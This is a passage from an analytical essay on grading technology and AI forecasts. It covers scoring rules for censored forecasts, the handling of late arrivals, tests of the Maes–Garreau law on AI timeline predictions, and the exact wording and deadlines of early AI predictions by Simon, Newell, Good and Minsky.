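The left-hand part grows with the probability the forecaster placed before the event, and the right-hand part with the probability placed after it. Avati and colleagues adapted this to censored cases, where the event hasn't happened by the time of grading, by keeping only the left-hand part, since nobody knows how much later the event will come. Suppose a forecaster's probability that the event has happened rises evenly from 0 now to 1 in year 40. If the event happens in year 10, the score is 0.21 + 5.63, or about 5.8. If grading stops in year 10 and the event hasn't happened, the score is 0.21.

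Avati and colleagues described their rule as proper. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues report in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) that later work showed it need not be. To see why, suppose the forecast above is exactly right and the grader reviews every case in year 10. A quarter of the events have happened by then, and each adds a penalty of 5.63 for the probability that the forecaster placed after year 10. The unfulfilled cases add no penalty for the years after the review. A forecaster who copies the honest curve up to year 10, and then claims that every remaining event will arrive the next day, avoids the 5.63 and scores about 1.4 better on average.

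The correction is to stop the right-hand part at the review date. When the length of observation varies, Jonkers and colleagues instead weight each later year by the chance that observers would still have been watching. They insist that these weights not come from the forecast being tested. In their experiments, some scores whose weights did come from that forecast ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

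All these rules need *Q*, and an undated claim doesn't provide it. The grader can't substitute *F*, because *F* describes when a phrase's deadline falls and *Q* describes when the speaker expected the event. Somebody who says "within a generation" may expect the event in ten years and allow the remaining years as a margin for error. If the grader makes up a *Q*, the score measures the grader's guess. The rules suit statements such as Kokotajlo's 30 percent chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which will score 0.49 if that happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

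### Late inventions in *The Year 2000*

A prediction that came true after its deadline is false under the definitions used so far. Many graders find that harsh and have dealt with lateness in different ways.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations under the heading "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", which gives every item the same deadline, the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half were "good and timely", meaning that they had occurred by then. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, and no other field did better than about 50 percent. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing capability and cost that already existed in 1967 and that the forecasters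 could extend.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the procedure. Eight experts rated each forecast independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet", something that might still happen
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

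Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed.

The scale has a category for late inventions, but the average vote doesn't always show whether an invention is late. Eight "Not Yet" votes, from judges who agree that the invention is late, average 3. Four "Okay" and four "Oops" votes also average 3, though these judges disagree about whether the invention exists. Reporting the number of votes in each category would distinguish these cases.

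The futurist Andy Hines wondered whether the panel had been too strict, so he reviewed the same hundred forecasts. He found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 percent were close. Counting the close ones would have raised the total to 74 percent, but he decided against it because "this was not horseshoes". Some of them may have been near misses in substance rather than timing, so extra time alone would have raised his count to at most 74 percent.

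### A window on both sides of the date

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a rule that gave forecasters some leeway. Her team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents. To be included, a forecast needed a clear horizon of at least ten years, an identifiable method and specific wording, and it had to be old enough to check. The team excluded eight because of their wording. It verified 435 of the remaining 761, then set aside 12 with errors of more than 23 years, which left 423.

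A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that means any time from 1997 to 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. Unlike with a deadline, a forecast also failed if the event came too early. Of the 12 forecasts with the largest errors, nine gave a date later than the actual one. One forecast in a 1964 document was that the military would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

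The results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare were:

| Method | Forecasts | Event came within the window | Event came at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 38 (49%) | 52 (67%) |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 15 (42%) | 25 (69%) |
| Models | 107 | 41 (38%) | 63 (59%) |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 40 (31%) | 64 (50%) |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 (17%) | 19 (33%) |

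Of the 423 forecasts, 152 came true within the window and 236 came true at some point, so ignoring the dates would raise the success rate from 36 to 56 percent. Some of the extra 84 came true early, so late arrivals account for only part of the rise.

Mullins concluded that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which she calculated would succeed 21 percent of the time. The evidence that expert opinion beat guessing is weak, since its success rate was 17 percent. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and passing that test does not show that a method is better.

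The calculation for guesses shows how much a wider window raises how often they succeed. A guess succeeds 8 percent of the time with a window of 10 percent, 21 percent of the time with a window of 30 percent, and 60 percent of the time with a window of 100 percent, which allows a ten-year forecast to be ten years out. These figures rest on the crude assumption that events are equally likely in every year of a 59-year period, but any generous window will count many lucky guesses as correct.

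The window also widens for longer forecasts. Mullins found no significant difference between forecasts of ten years, which succeeded 34 percent of the time, and those of more than 20 years, which succeeded 37 percent. But a ten-year forecast had three years of leeway on each side, and a 30-year forecast had nine. By her figures, a guess succeeds 12 percent of the time at ten years and 32 percent at 30. The longer forecasts therefore beat guessing by much less.

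She also reported that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. That finding has a censoring problem, because she left out forecasts of events that hadn't happened, which have no timing error to measure. Many of those forecasts were already overdue. The gap is widest for expert opinion, where events came on average about six years sooner than predicted. This makes the experts look too cautious, but the average covers only 19 of their 58 forecasts.

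### "Off on timing"

Forecasters often ask for more leeway than Mullins gave them. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes the excuses political experts in his study made when their predictions failed. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven of these excuses, including that the forecast was wrong only about the timing, that the predicted outcome almost happened, and that an unlikely shock intervened.

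Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained everything with one big idea, while "foxes" drew on many smaller ones and criticised their own views more readily. Hedgehogs predicted worse and relied more on the excuses. After a failed forecast, they changed their minds by 19 percent of the amount the rules of probability required, given the odds they had stated, compared with 59 percent for foxes.

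The excuses might still have been fair, so Tetlock gave the experts partial credit for wrong forecasts that they claimed as near misses. This helped the hedgehogs more, since they had more misses to excuse. But according to LeCompte, only implausibly large score adjustments closed the gap between the groups. The credit covered several kinds of near miss, so it doesn't measure how much leeway on timing alone would have changed the scores.

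Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, another review of the book, that experts often said their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none of them asked for the same allowance for other people whose predictions had failed. A grader who grants extra time on request will therefore grant it mostly to people who defend themselves well.

### Whether late arrivals deserve credit

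One argument for giving late arrivals some credit is that a deadline is an abrupt cutoff. Caplan won his bet about the European Union by a month. Somebody who predicted that Britain would leave before 2020 gets the same "false" as somebody who predicted that Germany would, although the first understood much more about European politics. The grade also doesn't reflect how far ahead the forecast looked, and a year's delay matters less after 30 years than after two. And if the grader inferred the deadline, there is little reason to insist on the exact year.

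That last argument weakens once the grader uses a range of deadlines. *F* already includes the longer readings, so adding a grace period counts the same doubt twice. In the "within a generation" example, the horizons extend to 35 years because the phrase might mean that long. Five years of grace would extend them to 40 without any new evidence about the phrase.

Giving credit for late arrivals can also mean marking two contradictory predictions correct. If one person says that a technology will arrive by 2000, another says that it won't, and it arrives in 2004, the sceptic was right, but a grader who accepts late arrivals marks the optimist correct too. People who acted on the predicted date may also have lost money. If a telephone company had built a video network for 1995 because somebody in 1970 predicted cheap video calls within 25 years, it would have waited ten years for customers.

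Lateness is worth recording separately from the verdict. With an entry such as "False, arrived ten years late on a 25-year horizon", the grader can distinguish a delay from a failure and still credit sceptics who doubted the deadline. Dividing the delay by the horizon (40 percent here) allows comparisons between long and short forecasts. For events that still haven't happened, the grader can write "at least" before the delay so that the slowest cases stay in the average.

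### Reporting several deadlines

For a single undated prediction, the most useful figure is often the length of the wait. If a technology promised "soon" arrived after 12 years, the grader can write "correct if 'soon' allows 12 years or more, otherwise false". If it hasn't arrived after 12 years, the grader can write "false if 'soon' allows 12 years or less, otherwise open". Readers can then apply their own idea of "soon", and the grader doesn't have to defend one.

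A grader with a collection of predictions should choose several deadlines before looking up any outcomes and report the results under all of them. Mullins's team read "soon" as one to five years, so five years is a reasonable strict deadline. Suppose ten people each predicted in 2000 that a different technology was coming soon. Eight of the technologies arrived, after 3, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14, 18 and 24 years, and two had not arrived by the end of 2026.

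| "Soon" allows | Correct | False | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 years | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 years | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 years | 8 | 0 | 2 |

If every deadline from 5 to 15 years is equally likely, the credits add up to 3.8 out of 10. This total is convenient for comparing groups of forecasters if the same range applies to all of them. But on its own, it doesn't show that the number of correct predictions triples between the 5-year and 15-year deadlines.

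## Do forecasters place breakthroughs within their own lifetimes?

Some people believe that a speaker's age, as well as their words, is evidence of an implied deadline. According to the Maes–Garreau law, forecasters tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive while they are still alive to benefit from it. If that were true, a grader could use the speaker's life expectancy to set a deadline for a "one day" prediction, even if the speaker never mentioned a lifetime.

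### The talk in Linz

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading, or copying their minds into computers. Maes had collected public predictions of when this would happen and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 70.

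Her result survives in an account by Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who labelled some of his predictions "not in my lifetime". Brooks attended the talk, and Maes had once worked for him as a postdoctoral researcher. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage from his book *Flesh and Machines*, in which he recalls that "the years matched up for each of them". He doesn't say how many people Maes had found or who they were. A perfect match would be remarkable in opinion data, and Brooks was writing about ten years later, so the original pattern may have been looser.

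Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The Ars Electronica festival catalogue lists her contribution under a different title, "Building Artificial Creatures".

The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar while writing *Radical Evolution*, a book about people who expect technology to transform human nature. He suggested that when a technology starts to seem achievable, people tend to predict that it will arrive within their own lifetimes. Garreau was talking about technology in general, whereas Maes had looked only at uploading.

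Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, combined the two observations in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog The Technium. The Maes-Garreau Point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly put it one year before the end of that person's life expectancy, which is age 79 for someone expected to live to 80. His law reads: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

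To support the claim that most forecasters place breakthroughs within their own lifetimes, Kelly and a researcher gathered all the predicted dates they could find for the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. Half of the dates came before the predictor's death, assuming that the predictor lived to 100. Even with such a generous lifespan, this falls short of "most". Kelly acknowledged that he had not looked at many predictions about other technologies.

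### A weak law and a strong one

Kelly's law says only that dates fall before the predictor's death. Maes reported that they fell at a particular age, near the end of life. People use the same name for both claims, but the evidence for one may not support the other. If *a* is the predictor's age, *L* the age at which the predictor can expect to die, and *w* the predicted wait in years, the two versions are:

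- **Weak**: most predicted dates fall before the predictor's expected death, so *w* is usually less than *L* − *a*.
- **Strong**: predicted dates cluster just before the predictor's expected death, so *w* is close to *L* − *a*.

Under the strong version, the predicted wait shrinks by a year for each year of the predictor's age. Among people who expect to reach 80, a 40-year-old would predict a breakthrough in about 40 years and a 70-year-old in about 10. The weak version can hold even if age has no influence. If everybody between 25 and 60 expected a breakthrough in ten years without considering their own lifespan, the weak version would hold perfectly.

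Kelly's essay contains two possible causes. One is the hope of rescue, which could produce the strong version if forecasters who think a technology is far off bring its date forward just enough to be saved by it. The other is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their death. That would keep predicted dates within forecasters' lifetimes, but it wouldn't explain any clustering near the end, and it should affect predictions of disaster as much as those of rescue.

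The Technium also lists several events that people expected around 2040, such as the peak of the world's population and China's economy overtaking America's. Kelly pointed out that most baby boomers, with a lifespan of about 80 years, would be dead by then. But somebody who was 25 when the essay appeared will be only 58 in 2040, so a young person who shared these expectations would be a counterexample to the strong version.

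### Lifespans of 70, 80 and 100

Maes used the age of 70 for her comparison, later tests used 80, and Kelly used 100. The choice can change the result. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, will turn 80 in 2028. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, by conversing in writing as well as a person, by 2029, and Kelly's chart gives 2045 as his date for the Singularity. If he is assumed to live to 80, these dates fall one year and 17 years after his death. If he is assumed to live to 100, they fall 19 years and three years before it. Someone who chooses the lifespan after seeing the predictions can therefore make either date fit the strong version.

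Kaj Sotala, who had sorted the predictions in the MIRI collection, tested the weak version on predictions of human-level AI in the discussion below *AI timeline predictions*. He assumed everybody would live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 fell before the predictor's expected death and 34 after. Some people had made several predictions, so he repeated the count using only each person's earliest prediction. That left 46, of which 19 fell before the expected death and 27 after.

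Both counts are slightly biased against the law because Sotala included people of unknown age whose predicted dates were so late that they would obviously be dead by then, but had to leave out those who gave early dates.

He also listed the gap between the predicted date and the expected death for 37 of the predictions, which makes it possible to try other lifespans. Assuming 70 instead of 80 moves every death ten years earlier, and assuming 100 moves it twenty years later:

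| Assumed lifespan | AI arrives by expected death | AI arrives within five years of expected death, before or after |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11 of 37 (30%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| 80 | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| 100 | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

The figures for 70 and 100 are approximate, because Sotala assumed that anyone already over 80 would die at their current age. But the weak version fails at a lifespan of 70 and does best at 100, where it passes comfortably, while the strong version does worst at 100. A fair test would use each person's life expectancy from a life table for the year of the statement, as a grader does for "in my lifetime", with that choice fixed before anyone looks at the predicted dates.

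### Dates close to the predictor's death

In the same 2012 post, Stuart Armstrong used Sotala's figures to test the strong version. Only 6 of the 37 predictions, or 16 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In their paper, Armstrong and Sotala found 12 of 55, or 22 percent, and concluded that the data did not support the law. Both counts come from the same collection, so together they are little more than one test.

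The five-year window favors the law in one respect, because it includes dates after expected death, which are no use to somebody hoping for rescue. Only 3 of the 37 dates fall in the year of expected death or the five years before it. A wider window gives the law more support, since 14 of the 37 dates (38 percent) fall within ten years of expected death, which looks like a cluster.

To judge whether 16, 22 or 38 percent is high, a grader needs to know what the percentage would be if forecasters' ages had no influence on their dates. Suppose there is one forecaster of every age from 30 to 70, all expect to live to 80, and all say that AI is 20 years away. Of these 41 people, 11 (27 percent) place it within five years of their expected death, 21 (51 percent) place it within ten, and 31 (76 percent) expect it by the time they die. These hypothetical forecasters fit both versions of the law better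 than the real ones do, even though age had no effect on their answers.

| Forecaster's age | Wait if everyone says 20 years | Age when AI arrives | Wait under the strong law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 years | 50 | 50 years |
| 40 | 20 years | 60 | 40 years |
| 50 | 20 years | 70 | 30 years |
| 60 | 20 years | 80 | 20 years |
| 70 | 20 years | 90 | 10 years |

For a forecaster aged 60, the habit of predicting a constant wait and the law give the same date. A sample made up mainly of people about that age will therefore show dates that closely match their deaths, whichever explanation is right. The forecasters Maes found may have been such a sample, but their ages are lost with the rest of her data. Young and old forecasters provide a better test because the two explanations give different dates for them. Sotala's chart of the AI predictions showed that younger people were more likely to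 expect AI within their lifetimes, which is the pattern a constant wait would produce. Under the strong version of the law, people of all ages would place AI just inside their lifetimes.

Armstrong thought that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to predict that AI would arrive just before their deaths, though he called the effect very weak. A habit of saying "25 or 30 years" would produce the same pattern, since a fifty-year-old would then be 75 or 80.

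A commenter on the post suggested a way to measure how many predicted dates would fall near the forecaster's death by chance. The tester pairs the forecasters' ages with the predicted waits at random, so that a 35-year-old might receive a 70-year-old's wait, and counts how many dates fall near death. The tester repeats this thousands of times and compares the real count with the shuffled ones. If everyone predicts a wait of 20 years, shuffling changes nothing, and the test correctly shows no effect of age. Sotala replied that the real data looked roughly like a random pairing, but he was judging by eye.

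### The correlation between age and wait

A more direct test is whether older people predict shorter waits. If the strong version held exactly, the predicted wait would fall in a straight line as age rose, giving a correlation of −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in the MIRI dataset, where zero would mean no straight-line relationship, so the strong version fits these data very poorly.

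It doesn't quite exclude a looser form. If people's waits scatter widely around the wait that the law predicts, the correlation will be closer to zero:

*r* = −*σ*ₐ / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ₑ²)

Here *σ*ₐ is the standard deviation of the forecasters' ages, and *σ*ₑ is the standard deviation of the scatter, which the formula assumes is unrelated to age. With 12 years for ages and 40 for the scatter, the correlation is only −0.29. In a sample of 50 people, chance alone would often produce correlations up to about 0.28 in either direction. A few extreme dates, such as the prediction in the MIRI collection for the year 3012, can also obscure the pattern among the other forecasters. Correlating age with the rank order of the waits instead of their length would reduce that problem. AI Impacts concludes that the law, if it applies to human-level AI at all, is very weak or masked by something else.

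Repeated predictions by one person could push the correlation the other way. Kurzweil called 2029 one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions. As long as he keeps to that date, his wait shrinks by a year for every year he ages, as it would under the strong version of the law. But the same is true of anyone who keeps to a date, whatever their reason for choosing it. A dataset with many such repetitions could seem to confirm the law, so Sotala was right to use only one prediction from each person when he calculated the gaps.

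### The habit of saying twenty years

The predictions in the MIRI collection fit a customary waiting time better than they fit the forecasters' lifespans. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of 95 predictions (36 percent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" and 13 of the other 33. The labels turned out to be unreliable, but this doesn't affect the total. According to *AI timeline predictions*, half of all predictions with waits of up to 75 years fell between 15 and 30 years ahead.

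By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed. Most dated from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding and interest collapsed. Their waits were distributed much like those of the other predictions, except that none were very long. Forecasters working decades apart, with very different computers, had therefore often predicted similar waits. Those waits can't all have been right, because the same wait counted from a later year gives a later date.

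The usual explanation is that a technology 20 years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong. This fits a 50-year-old, but a 30-year-old who says "20 years" will probably still be in the field when the date arrives. If forecasters were choosing dates that fall after their retirement, younger forecasters would predict longer waits than older ones, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be negative. The near-zero correlation therefore counts against this explanation too, at least in its simple form.

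The cluster may also have other causes. Twenty is a round number, and the rule that reduced ranges to their midpoints may have produced part of the cluster. Forecasters may also copy one another. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review of forecasts of AI powerful enough to transform society, found that most of the recent median dates fell 10 to 40 years ahead. It warned against reading too much into this rough agreement, partly because forecasters influence each other and partly because of "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that strong AI is always 30 years away.

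### Kelly's list and the people missing from it

Kelly's chart is weaker evidence than either AI count because many of its dates don't represent what the forecasters believed. The chart gives no references. It lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom under 2004, although he spread his estimate over the whole twenty-first century and beyond. It lists the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky under 2005, the low end of a 2005–2020 range that he had since abandoned. It lists Marvin Minsky under 2070, although he had also given a range of "5 to 500" years. Using the low end of that range, as Kelly did for Yudkowsky, would have put AI five years away.

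The chart uses 2045 for Kurzweil, his date for the Singularity, which he defines as a milestone in total computing power. He expected technologies for extending life and copying brains in the decade before. If the law is about escaping death, the chart should have used those earlier dates. Assuming he lives to 80, they would still fall after his death, but by fewer years.

The list also leaves out Alan Turing, whose 1950 prediction was for about 2000, when he would have been 88. It omits others who expected superintelligent machines only long after their deaths. Searching for the word "Singularity" probably missed people who discussed the same idea in other words.

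Even a thorough search would over-represent people who expect the technology soon, because they have more reason to write about it. Suppose 100 people aged 50 expect to live to 80, and their predicted dates for uploading are spread evenly over the next century, so 30 of them expect it in their lifetimes. If half of those 30 publish their predictions, but only a tenth of the other 70 do, a search will find 15 dates before the forecaster's expected death and 7 after. Among the published forecasters, 68 percent expect uploading in their lifetimes, although the true share is 30 percent and nobody has shifted a date out of hope. Maes's sample of people who had publicly predicted uploading could easily have had this bias. It could explain a result in favour of the weak version, but not one in which the forecasters all chose dates when they would be about 70.

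A better test would choose people by some other standard, such as having published in a field, and ask them for their ages and a range of dates. It would include people who doubt the technology will ever arrive.

### Uploading and longer lives

AI Impacts offers a defence of the law that the AI counts can't rule out. If the cause is the wish to avoid death, the effect should be strongest for technologies that could save the forecaster's life, such as uploading or a Singularity. Human-level AI doesn't save anybody by itself. The law could therefore hold for the predictions Maes studied even if it fails for human-level AI.

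The distinction is reasonable, but some forecasters would not accept it. The Technium describes Maes's colleagues as believing that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading at once. To someone who believes this, the arrival of AI is nearly as good as the arrival of uploading, so the same hope should affect both predicted dates. Researchers could look for the effect among these forecasters alone, but the published counts don't separate them from other AI forecasters.

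Life extension is the most natural place to look. At 53, Kurzweil forecast that gains in life expectancy would outpace ageing by 2011, a wait of 10 years. At 68, he gave the date as 2029, a wait of 13 years. Under the strong version, in which forecasters set the date by their own death, a lifespan of 80 would have given waits of 27 and then 12 years. Both of his dates fell within or close to an ordinary lifetime, but his waits changed little, which fits a habitual wait better than a date set by his own death, though one person's predictions can't settle the matter.

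Maes noticed that the colleagues who hoped to be uploaded were all men, and she suggested that pregnancy and birth might give women a more concrete sense of renewing themselves. If she is right, the law should be weaker among women. The MIRI collection can't be used to test this because nearly all its predictors were men.

The law fails for human-level AI, and AI Impacts treats this as some evidence that wishful thinking has little influence on AI forecasts. It suggests also checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. This check would be useful because hope can shorten a forecast without tying it to the forecaster's death. For example, a 30-year-old who wants AI may predict it in ten years as easily as in fifty.

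### Evidence since 2023

The best recent evidence on age comes from the general public. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 people from a random sample of adults in Sweden, carried out between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments. For each yes, they chose how soon they expected it, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

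Older respondents tended to expect a shorter wait for superintelligent machines beyond human control (rank correlation −0.19) and for a major rise in unemployment (−0.13). A rank correlation compares the order of people's answers instead of their size. Both correlations are negative, as the strong version predicts, but small. Age accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the ranks for superintelligence (the square of −0.19).

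The hope of rescue is also an unlikely cause because older people expected mass unemployment and uncontrollable machines sooner than younger people did, and hardly anybody hopes to live to see those. Kelly's other idea, that people can't picture the world after their own death, fits better because it applies to bad events too. Explanations unrelated to death also fit better, such as differences between generations in what they have read about AI.

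The survey's answer scale limits what it can show either way. A 30-year-old and a 50-year-old can each expect to live for more than 20 years, so if both placed an event at the end of their lives, both would choose "more than 20 years". Under the strong version, only older respondents would answer differently. Many who expected human-level AI chose this top category, so their answers could mean 25 years or 100. Respondents expected major medical breakthroughs within 6 to 10 years. Nearly everyone can expect to live that long, so this answer fits the weak version but doesn't show that lifespan affected it.

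Surveys of AI researchers give less direct evidence on age but more on how predicted waits change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. Their expected dates differed by 11 years depending on where they had studied. Any test of age has to allow for this, because if researchers from one region are younger on average, a regional difference can look like an effect of age. In the 2022 edition of the survey, researchers' years of work in their area were almost unrelated to the wait they predicted. More experienced researchers tended to expect a slightly longer wait, contrary to the strong version, though experience is only a rough guide to age.

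In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, or 24 years ahead, which is within the old cluster of 15 to 25 years. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which puts the 2022 median at 2060, or 38 years ahead. If researchers always predicted the same wait, the median would have moved one year later, to 2061, and if they tied their dates to their own deaths, it would have stayed at about 2060. Neither habit explains the 13-year drop. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the two venues used in 2022 gave answers much like everyone else's, so the wider sample probably isn't the reason. The simplest explanation is that researchers changed their minds after a year of rapid progress.

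Prediction markets and models based on computing power have since moved further from the old pattern. By early 2026, their central estimates for artificial general intelligence were in the 2030s, roughly 4 to 14 years ahead. Nearly everyone who works on AI can expect to live that long, so the weak version will hold for most current forecasts, but readers won't be able to infer anything about the forecasters from that. By contrast, the researchers' median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 93 years after the survey and beyond the life expectancy of anyone who took part.

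### Using a lifespan as a deadline

A grader who sets the deadline for "one day" at the end of the speaker's life assumes that the speaker expected to see the event. Suppose two people in 2000, aged 30 and 70, both said that a computer would one day write a prize-winning novel, and a computer did so in 2025. With a lifespan of 80 years, the deadlines are 2050 and 2010, so the younger speaker is graded right and the older one wrong, even though neither mentioned a lifetime. The tests on dated AI predictions do not support treating the speakers differently.

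The same deadlines would also invalidate any later test of the law, because the grader's rule would determine the result. If a grader sets every deadline at the speaker's expected death and then measures the gap between the two, the gap is always zero. If the grader also assumes the same lifespan for everyone, the correlation between a speaker's age and the wait until the deadline is exactly −1.

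A few such entries can distort a dataset. Suppose that 8 of 40 stated dates, or 20 percent, fall within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the grader adds ten undated predictions and sets each deadline at the end of the predictor's life, the count rises to 18 of 50, or 36 percent. Anyone who later sees only the names and years would find more support for the law than the forecasters' own dates provide.

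Habitual waits have the same problem. A compiler who converts "within a generation" to 25 years and "soon" to 15 adds entries to the cluster between 15 and 25 years. Enough of these entries can also hide a real effect of age, because they give young and old speakers the same wait. Neither pattern can be tested on dates that the compiler chose with it in mind, or on dates from a fixed conversion that happens to produce it.

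If someone predicts an event "in my lifetime", a life table gives a reasonable deadline for grading. The statement counts towards the weak version because the speaker placed the event before their own death. It can't count towards the strong version, since a 30-year-old who says it may expect the event in five years or in fifty. A count for the weak version must also include predictions of "not in my lifetime", as Brooks said of the Hyperloop, or it will contain only statements that agree with the law.

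To keep these uses apart, the grader can add a column to the record for the origin of each date: stated by the speaker, inferred from the text, converted from a phrase, or calculated from a lifespan. A test of the strong version should use only dates that speakers stated, with one prediction per person. The grader can still use the other dates for grading.

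## Verdicts on AI predictions made before 2000

Writers on AI still quote six predictions, made between 1863 and 1967, about thinking machines. Samuel Butler and Marvin Minsky gave no date for theirs. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and I. J. Good set deadlines for the other four. These four are useful for comparison because a grader can remove a deadline as easily as add one. Writers often drop a word or a condition when they quote these predictions, so a grader needs to check the wording first.

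### Butler's "ages" and Minsky's "generation"

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals and plants. He wrote that "the time will come when the machines will hold the real supremacy" on Earth, and called this "simply a question of time".

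Butler's only other hint about timing is an earlier sentence, "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." He also used "ages" for the past. After tracing the mechanical kingdom from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, he wrote that it had sprung up "in these last few ages". If a few ages cover the history of machinery, one age must last at least centuries. But he set no end date, and he thought that the machines were already gaining ground "day by day" and that if people could no longer destroy them, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

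A careful reader would therefore record the deadline as "none". A grader who insists on a number might read "ages" as 100 years, which gives 1963, or as 1,000 years, which gives 2863, but nothing else in the letter supports either number. The letter is also partly satire, since it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and some graders would exclude it for that reason alone. Butler closed by offering to return to the subject "at some future and indefinite period", and he did so in his novel *Erewhon* in 1872.

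Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". Many quotations omit the first half, which matters to a grader because "few" allows exceptions and because it is easier to check what machines can do than whether a problem is "substantially" solved. If a generation is 25 to 32 years, the deadline falls between 1992 and 1999.

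### The four dated predictions

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote their predictions for a dinner of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon gave the address on 14 November 1957, and the text appeared early the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Answering a colleague's question by email, Simon (1998) confirmed that the predictions came from the 1957 meeting, though some later accounts date them to 1956.

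The lecture contained four predictions "to be realized within the next ten years". The first was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". Many quotations leave out the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition", which appears in the fuller text in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to an email list. The second was that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Some quotations drop "new", which makes the prediction look easier, because a computer might then pass by proving an old theorem again. The other two predictions, about music and psychology, are not graded here.

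The deadline was 14 November 1967 if counted from the lecture. A generous grader could count from the year of publication instead and extend the deadline to the end of 1968.

The same lecture contains an undated prediction, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. Simon and Newell expected that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The dated predictions help to set an earliest deadline for this one, since a machine can hardly match the whole range of human thought before it can play championship chess. But the passage sets no latest deadline, so this prediction can never fail, even though it is much bolder than the dated ones, which could fail in 1967.

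Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. The book reprints essays from 1960, so the sentence may be five years older than the book. The deadline is therefore either 1980 or 1985. The word "capable" also matters because it limits the prediction to what machines could do, even if employers still preferred people.

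In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one "within the twentieth century". That puts the deadline at the end of 2000, or the end of 1999 as most people count centuries. Because the deadline is a fixed date, the statement date affects only the length of the horizon.

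### Which of the events have happened

Chess has the clearest fulfilment date. On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The title was not at stake, and no computer has ever held it. A strict reader might say that the condition about the rules applies, since the championship is open only to people. The prediction still fails for 1967. Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that played in human tournaments that year, was about as good as an ordinary club player, so it was too weak to win the title even if the rules had allowed it to compete.

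Three of the other predictions depend on how much AI can do now. In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that people had built AI systems that outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks "well-defined enough to judge". This is a convenient standard for judging the three predictions, although his post, *LLMs and self-referentiality*, was about something else.

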